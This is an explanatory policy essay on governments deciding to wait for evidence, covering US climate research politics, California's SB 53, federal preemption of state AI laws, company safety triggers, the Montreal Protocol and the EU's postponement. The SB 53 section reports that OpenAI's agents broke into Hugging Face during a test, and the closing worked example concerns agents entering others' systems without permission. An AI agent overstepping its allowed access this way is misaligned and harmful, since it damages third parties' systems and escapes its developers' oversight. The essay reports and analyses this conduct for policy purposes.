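In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry, brought together people from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative organisations to plan a campaign on climate science. Their draft plan defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become part of the "conventional wisdom". By that definition, research that removed the uncertainties would have been a defeat. They also proposed to recruit and train five scientists who were new to the public debate. The *New York Times* revealed the plan that April, and the institute described it as only a proposal, so it is better evidence of what the planners wanted than of what they did.

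In a 2002 memo, Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave his party's politicians similar advice on what to say. He warned that voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled, so the party should continue to make the lack of certainty a "primary issue". He thought the scientific debate was closing against his side but had not yet closed. The memo doesn't show that anyone in the White House designed the research programme to follow his advice. In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong about climate change.

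Philip Cooney, a lawyer who had led the American Petroleum Institute's work on climate, became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality in 2001. In 2002 and 2003 he edited drafts of the federal climate research programme's reports that government scientists had already approved. In one draft, the scientists had written that it was difficult to attribute biological changes to climate change, and he changed this to "extremely difficult". He also crossed out a paragraph on shrinking glaciers and snowpack.

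Rick Piltz, who worked for the programme, resigned in March 2005 and gave the drafts to the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The *New York Times* published them in June. Cooney resigned two days later and soon went to work for ExxonMobil. In December 2007 the Democratic majority of a House committee reported that Cooney and his colleagues had made at least 294 changes to the strategic plan. It classed 181 as exaggerating or emphasising uncertainty and 113 as playing down the human role in warming.

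Cooney told the committee that he had relied on the Academy's 2001 report, which described large uncertainties, and that reviewing such documents was a normal part of his job. Many of the changes were small, and the National Research Council praised the final plan despite them. But Cooney, a lawyer without scientific training, was changing scientists' descriptions of their own findings, mostly in the direction his former employer preferred. This is strong evidence against one White House office, but weaker evidence about the scientists and managers in thirteen agencies who ran the programme, some of whom objected.

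### What the research achieved

The programme's first report is the best argument in its favour. Satellites had measured the temperature of the lower atmosphere since 1979. John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, calculated from these measurements that the lower atmosphere had hardly warmed, although surface thermometers showed clear warming. In climate models, the lower atmosphere warms at least as fast as the surface. People who doubted global warming therefore had good reason to cite the satellite data, and they often did.

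The programme asked scientists from the competing groups, including Christy, to write a joint report. While they were working, another team found a mistake in how Christy and Spencer corrected for the drift of the satellites' orbits. A drifting satellite passes over each place a little earlier or later in the day every year, which can look like a change in climate. Christy and Spencer fixed the mistake. According to the joint report, published in the spring of 2006, the large discrepancy in the global figures no longer existed, because scientists had corrected errors in both the satellite and the weather balloon records. Some disagreement about the tropics remained.

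Here the research addressed a specific question, and people on both sides of the dispute put their names to the answer. The administration published it even though it removed one of the best arguments for doubt. Two years earlier, the administration had sent Congress an analysis that found greenhouse gases were the only likely explanation for recent warming. According to the American Institute of Physics, the secretaries of energy and commerce and the president's science adviser signed letters endorsing that analysis.

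The administration accepted this unwelcome result but proposed no new practical measures. In 2005 it also cut important satellite missions from NASA's budget and reduced the money for analysing data that NASA already had. These cuts are hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for better evidence.

Bush had preferred the research programme to emission limits, but its reports had more influence after he left office. When EPA decided in 2009 whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, it relied heavily on the programme's 21 reports, along with those of the IPCC and the National Research Council. The next president needed that evidence to set emission limits.

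### Disputes about values

Two scholars of science policy, Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke Jr., argued during these years that both parties expected too much from research. They wrote that disputes about climate policy are often about how much to spend for future generations, how far governments should control industry, and which countries should pay, and that more facts don't settle these questions. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), Sarewitz added that research can deepen a dispute, because the world is complicated enough for each side to find sound studies that support its position.

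In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke compares two groups of people. The first group hears that a tornado is coming. Its members all want to live, so once they know where the tornado is, they know what to do. The second group is debating abortion. A lecture on embryology will change few minds, because the members disagree about what matters. Pielke thought politicians often treated climate change like the tornado when it was closer to the abortion debate.

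Their argument explains why the research goals of 2003 could not have settled US climate policy. It also applies to people who want action, because a president can accept every IPCC finding and still think that cutting emissions costs too much. Pielke had already warned in 1995 that the programme was not providing the usable information Congress had asked for. He and Sarewitz wanted more attention to options that people with different values could support, such as better energy technology and protection against storms.

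But the argument can go too far. Luntz advised his party to stress uncertainty because he expected voters to change their minds if they thought the science was settled. If he was right, facts mattered a great deal to the public, whether or not they mattered to party leaders. Research can also correct factual mistakes in some disputes that appear to be about values, as the satellite report did.

### A law that named a decision

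Unlike the 1990 Act, which called only for information, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to act once it makes a specific finding. EPA must limit any air pollutant from new vehicles that in its judgment contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", as quoted in The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule*. This sets a fairly low bar for evidence, since a reasonable expectation of danger is enough.

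In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it considered the science uncertain. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in April 2007. It held that EPA could decline to decide because of uncertainty only if the uncertainty was so deep that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment, and that the agency then had to say so.

EPA staff concluded that greenhouse gases were dangerous and emailed their finding to the White House in December 2007. The *New York Times* reported the following June that officials there knew what the email contained and left it unopened. In July 2008 EPA asked the public for comments instead of issuing a finding. It issued the endangerment finding in December 2009, under President Barack Obama. The trigger was well written, but it failed for more than two years because Congress had set no deadline, so a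 reluctant administration could wait until its term ended.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Someone who opposes a measure because the science is uncertain should want the uncertainty reduced. The second Trump administration is an imperfect test of whether such opponents do, because most of its officials did not serve under either Bush and they argue less from uncertainty.

On 29 July 2025 EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding. The Energy Department published a supporting report in which five researchers, including Christy and Spencer, wrote that warming "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed". *The State of the Science 1 Year On*, in the American Geophysical Union's magazine Eos, reports that the American Meteorological Society identified five basic flaws in the report, and that in September the National Academies concluded that the endangerment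 finding was accurate and "beyond scientific dispute". It also reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, dismissed the Academies' review as partisan.

EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, EPA was relying mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. If that is correct, no further research could justify the standards. The change of argument supports Sarewitz and Pielke, since the opponents of regulation kept their position after uncertainty had become harder to defend.

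The repeal is in force while opponents challenge it in court. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, as CBS News' *Trump administration sued over reversal of key climate finding* reported, and 24 states joined a second case in March. In June, Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups were also challenging the procedure EPA had used. By mid-August the appeals court had not scheduled arguments on the substance, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal.

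#### Cuts to research

The Trump administration cut climate research while challenging its conclusions. In April 2025 it cancelled the contract for the staff who coordinated the 1990 programme. On 28 April it dismissed the people writing the sixth national assessment, telling them that it was re-evaluating the report's scope, according to AFP's *US climate assessment thrown into doubt as Trump dismisses authors* (2025). By July the website holding the earlier assessments was offline.

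Other cuts affected measurements and international work. The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back* describes how the administration stopped paying for the staff of an IPCC working group and has tried to cut climate research more widely. The magazine is strongly critical of the administration, but *'Trying to bury the science'*, an AFP report published in The Straits Times in August 2026, gives a similar account. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had just dropped its yearly Arctic report, published since 2006, without giving a reason.

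The administration later restored the research programme and in July 2026 put Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist, in charge. Green notes in *New Leader of Major US Climate Program Doesn’t Believe the Science* that Wielicki has no background in climate science and often disputes that people are responsible for warming. A White House spokesperson said that the programme had been "a vehicle for political agendas instead of sound science" and would now fulfil its legal mandate. If officials sincerely believed this, closing the old programme would be consistent with wanting better evidence, but they would still need to replace it with research that could prove them wrong.

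#### Revising the 2023 assessment

In August 2026 the programme's new leaders proposed amending the national assessment published three years earlier. They want to label its highest-emission scenario implausible and keep it out of federal decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026), they cite a May 2025 presidential order directing agencies to avoid "highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions".

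They have a point about the scenario, which assumes heavy use of coal, oil and gas with little climate policy and leads to at least 4°C of warming. Climate scientists themselves now consider it implausible because renewable energy has grown and emissions have risen more slowly. They had already planned to drop it from the next international report. An agency that treated it as the most likely future would overspend on protection.

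The way the officials are correcting it is harder to defend. They did not consult the authors, and the administration had stopped the sixth assessment, in which scientists would normally have updated the scenarios. In *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, a post for a group that campaigns for access to environmental data, Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) note that the proposal adds no caveat to the most optimistic scenario, in which emissions fall steeply and people remove carbon dioxide from the air. Officials who only wanted realistic scenarios would have examined both ends of the range. About 100 comments had arrived when the comment period closed on 9 September, and the administration has not said when it will decide.

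Both sides now appeal to the 1990 Act. The Climate Working Group's undated draft *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* argues that the 2023 assessment fails to meet the Act's requirements and must be replaced. Many of the dismissed authors have contributed to *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States*, a paper on what future assessments should cover, published in a scientific journal in September 2026.

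So far the administration has done badly on the test. It disputed the evidence for warming's harms while ending or reducing much of the work that would have improved that evidence. The next assessment is due in 2027. The administration's claim to have wanted less uncertainty will be more credible if Wielicki chooses authors with a range of views, lets the National Academies review the draft as they did in 2023, and publishes findings that the White House dislikes.

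## How to wait without waiting for ever

A government that decides to wait for evidence can still commit to using it. It can require companies to produce the evidence, agree in advance which findings will lead to which measures, or set a date to reconsider the decision. Governments and AI companies have tried each of these, with mixed results.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for evidence-seeking policies. All of them are process regulation, so none would limit what companies may build or release:

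- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register their most advanced systems, including those they keep for internal use.
- They would document each system's purpose and size, their own risk assessment, an independent one, their plans for reducing risk, what they observe after release, their security, their use of computing power, and any procedure for shutting the system down.
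- Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would label AI-generated content, report serious incidents promptly, and not punish whistleblowers.

The goal on shutdown shows how light these rules are. A company would have to record whether it has a shutdown procedure, but it would not need to have one.

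Written records may also change how companies behave. If engineers have to write down a danger and the company releases the product anyway, a court can later see that the company knew. Casper and colleagues expect this to push companies to fix problems. But it works only if someone outside the company reads the records and can act on them.

Some object that 15 sets of duties would be too much work. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most expensive ones, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, but not for a small company that has promised nothing. Others fear that the information would lead to heavier rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that it can, but say this would happen because the evidence had persuaded policymakers. Their reply assumes that policymakers read the evidence fairly,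 but a company that searches hard for faults and reports them all may look more dangerous than a rival that never searches for them.

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues rated seven jurisdictions on the 15 goals. The table gives the totals of their ratings, with notes on what has changed or needs correcting.

| | Met | Partly met or proposed | Not met | Changes and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
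| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025; duties for high-risk uses postponed |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 | More detailed labelling rules since September 2025 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 | Its main AI law took effect in January 2026 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 | Rated on a bill that only the Senate had passed |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 | The bill behind the four partial ratings had lapsed in January 2025 |
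| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 | No comprehensive federal law; reporting laws in some states |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 | Still no law on frontier AI |

The totals are only a rough guide, because a label on a synthetic image counts as much as an independent risk assessment. A government with a high total may still use the information badly. China's registration rules, for example, also help officials control what chatbots tell people about politics.

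### California's year of waiting

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had also led the 2024 article calling for a high standard of evidence.

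The report did not settle how dangerous advanced AI is, and noted that experts still disagreed about the probability of severe harm. But it rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, and accepted modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also recommended measures that both sides of the dispute could support, including public disclosure, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm.

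They endorsed no particular bill, and Newsom was not obliged to act on their advice. The call for evidence led to a law because Wiener drew heavily on the report in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The research did more to identify a law that enough people could accept than to change anyone's estimate of the danger.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on it. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it at least once a year, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a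 summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report such risks.

The new law left out most of what had made SB 1047 controversial, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) and the law firm ZwillGen describe.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
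| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties | Liability for harm, and fines based on the cost of training | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure and reporting rules |
| Cloud computing companies | Must check who their customers are | No duty |

An early version of SB 53 would also have let the attorney general write further rules. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

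#### What the law missed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported, though many people would expect an AI incident law to cover it. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception only if it happens outside an evaluation. The agents physically hurt nobody, and they were taking a test at the time.

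The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, but according to Mission Local, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, since the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. Lofgren said she did not regret opposing the earlier bill.

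A narrow definition is a serious fault in a law meant to produce evidence. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. The reporting duty in the worked example was justified only if it raised the chance of an answer far enough, and a duty that excludes most near misses may not do that. OpenAI itself has since asked California to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

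The state also has few ways to check what companies tell it. A company must follow its own published plan, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that companies disclose their intentions without having to prove that their safeguards work.

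Much of the evidence is not public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature and the federal government. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary, but Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, notes that it won't identify the models involved. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about security holes, but it also means that a hospital choosing between two models won't know which one caused the incidents.

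Supporters of the narrow law can reply that a broader one had already failed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that researchers haven't yet agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour, so disclosure lets lawmakers learn before they write detailed requirements. This is a good argument for starting with SB 53 if the legislature uses what it learns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also calls the law a first step and recommends stronger independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, also worked on the one for Newsom and has since moved to Anthropic, a company the law regulates.

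Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state measures built around published safety plans.

### Stopping the states

While states were writing these laws, federal politicians were trying to prevent them. The dates below come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

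- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** President Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws lose access to some federal broadband money.
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.
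- **July 2026:** They introduce a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting.
- **November 2026:** Trahan proposes to let states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one.

These measures could have reduced the evidence, depending on what replaced the state laws. The 2025 moratorium included no federal reporting duty to replace them. It would have come three months before SB 53 and could have left the country with no law requiring AI developers to report incidents.

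The June 2026 draft is harder to judge, because it would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). California requires no audits, so regulators might have learned more about those four companies than they do under SB 53. But for three years no state could have corrected a gap in the federal rules. If Congress had copied California's definition of an incident, for example, the states could not have extended it after the attack on Hugging Face. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

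People who want one national rule have good reasons too. At the same event Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small businesses. States may also define AI products differently, which would make the evidence worse as well as more expensive, since nobody can add up incident reports from states that count different things. Fiefia himself wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders.

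Schruers's association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The association's own economist assumed that faster adoption, so the figure is weak evidence.

Some of the opposition has been to rules meant mainly to produce information. Fiefia's Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and child-protection plans for chatbots, and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes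 federal limits on state AI laws, says the new version drops many testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Trahan's proposal to override only weaker state laws would protect the states' evidence but give companies less of the uniformity they want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but none of the speakers Keith reported on was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

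### Triggers set by AI companies

Several AI companies have adopted triggers of their own. A company chooses a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests each new model, and if one crosses the threshold, the company must add certain safeguards or hold the model back.

A trigger has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose safeguards take a year to build and the dangerous ability doubles every four months. The ability will grow eightfold in that year, so the company should set the trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, it will grow about 3.3-fold, and a trigger at 30% of the dangerous level is low enough. A low trigger will sometimes go off for a harmless model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that such false alarms create pressure to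 relax the rules, and that a trigger that goes off too late lets harm build up unnoticed.

#### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has partly replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

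Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. This may well be true, but it was also true in 2023, when the company made the promise. In the general problem Mengesha describes, a company that slows down bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit. A voluntary trigger is therefore least reliable when competition is fiercest, which is an argument for putting the trigger into law.

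SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires large developers to follow their published plans, but they may rewrite those plans if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

#### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's safety framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the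 model's full abilities.

The trigger led OpenAI to restrict a model it could have sold without limits. The release did not necessarily break the framework, which lets OpenAI go ahead once it judges its safeguards sufficient. A "Critical" rating therefore did not mean "do not release." OpenAI had also defined the level, tested the model and approved the safeguards itself. Judging a trigger requires knowing which measure follows, who decides that the threshold has been reached, and whether that person would lose money by admitting it.

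#### Making a trigger binding

Mengesha also criticises company triggers for treating each kind of danger separately. Suppose an AI agent disrupts computer networks and this disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Under current policies, nobody has agreed in advance who should respond. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file their plans for the same set of scenarios. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they did not act when their own trigger was met.

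A bond has to be larger than the profit from ignoring the trigger. A company that would lose $500 million by delaying a model has little reason to delay it to save a $100 million bond. If a company can lose money only when its tests find something, it also has a reason to test badly. An agreement can reduce this problem by letting outsiders do the testing, or by treating a missing result like a bad one.

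### Fixed dates

A date is easier to enforce than a trigger, because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But a date doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the ten-year study of acid rain showed.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of governments acting while they were still learning. Two years earlier they had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts. When they met in Montreal, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) or natural air movements had caused the hole over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that negotiators relied on global models and left the Antarctic hole aside.

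On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and to halve it by the late 1990s. Within weeks, scientists who had flown instruments through the ozone hole reported that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest, which was strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole.

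Governments could respond quickly because the Montreal Protocol set out when and how they would reconsider its limits. It required a review in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with panels of experts reporting beforehand. Governments could tighten the limits on gases already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. If they could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority could impose the change on everyone, provided that its members accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had longer and received money to help them switch.

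The original cuts were too weak, and chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising if governments had stopped there. The protocol relied on regular reviews rather than an automatic trigger, and its voting rule prevented one reluctant country from blocking everyone else. A first measure can therefore be modest if it is easy to strengthen.

CFCs were easier to control than AI is likely to be. A few companies made most of them, substitutes became available, and scientists could measure the gases in the air without asking the manufacturers. In 2018 researchers found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody can check AI companies' reports from a distance like that, so an AI agreement needs stronger rights to inspect their records.

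#### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing. Similar rules for AI in products such as medical devices were to follow a year later. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, so the EU postponed both dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

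The European Commission first proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. This would have matched the duties more closely to companies' ability to comply, but the start would also have depended on committees that had already missed their deadlines. The final law has fixed dates, so companies can plan and the public can see when the wait is supposed to end.

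For the 16 months of the postponement, people who apply for jobs or loans go without protections they would otherwise have had. Other parts of the act still apply, including duties for the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026. This is a defensible way to wait, but it has a drawback that will grow if the EU does it again. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early while their slower competitors saved it, and next time more of them may put off preparing because they expect another delay.

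### The terms of a sound agreement to wait

An agreement to wait should name the question, the date, who gets access to the data, who pays, what happens in the meantime, what finding leads to action, and who judges whether that finding has been made. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that developers need approval before they give AI agents open access to the internet. If it decides to wait a year, it could write:

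| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How often do agents enter other people's computer systems without permission, and how much do the developers' safeguards reduce this? |
| Date | First results after six months, final results after twelve |
| Data access | Independent investigators may search all records, including those of tests and training, and publish without the companies' approval |
| Funding | Companies pay for the whole study in advance, into a fund that the regulator controls |
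| Interim measures | Developers report every unauthorised entry within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt, and test new agents offline first |
| Trigger | The approval rule takes effect if investigators confirm three serious entries, if a company withholds records, or if the final results are late |
| Judge | A panel of five people without financial ties to AI developers, which must publish its reasons |

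The research question has to be one the data can answer. If investigators check 3,000 agent runs chosen at random and find no break-ins, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 involves a break-in. For a company with a billion runs, that still allows up to a million break-ins. Random checks can show that a problem isn't common, but investigators have to search all the records for signs of trouble to find rare incidents.

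The choice of three serious entries is partly political. A legislature could choose ten if it worries more about losing useful products, or one if it worries more about attacks. It should set the number before anyone knows the results, because afterwards each side will prefer whichever number favours its position.

The trigger for late results needs particular care, because the rule's supporters might gain from a slow study if the rule takes effect whenever the study is late, while its opponents gain if the rule does not take effect. Since the companies hold the records in this example, it makes sense for them to bear most of the risk of delay. If the investigators caused the delay, the panel could allow one short extension.

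The panel's members also need expert knowledge, and many people with it work for AI companies or used to. The legislature could let company engineers give evidence but not vote. It could also pay members enough that good people accept the job, and bar them from joining an AI developer for a year or two after they leave.

No agreement can stop a later legislature from changing its mind, just as nothing stopped Anthropic from rewriting its own policy. But if the rule takes effect by default, legislators who want to postpone it have to vote in public and give a new date, as European lawmakers did in 2026.
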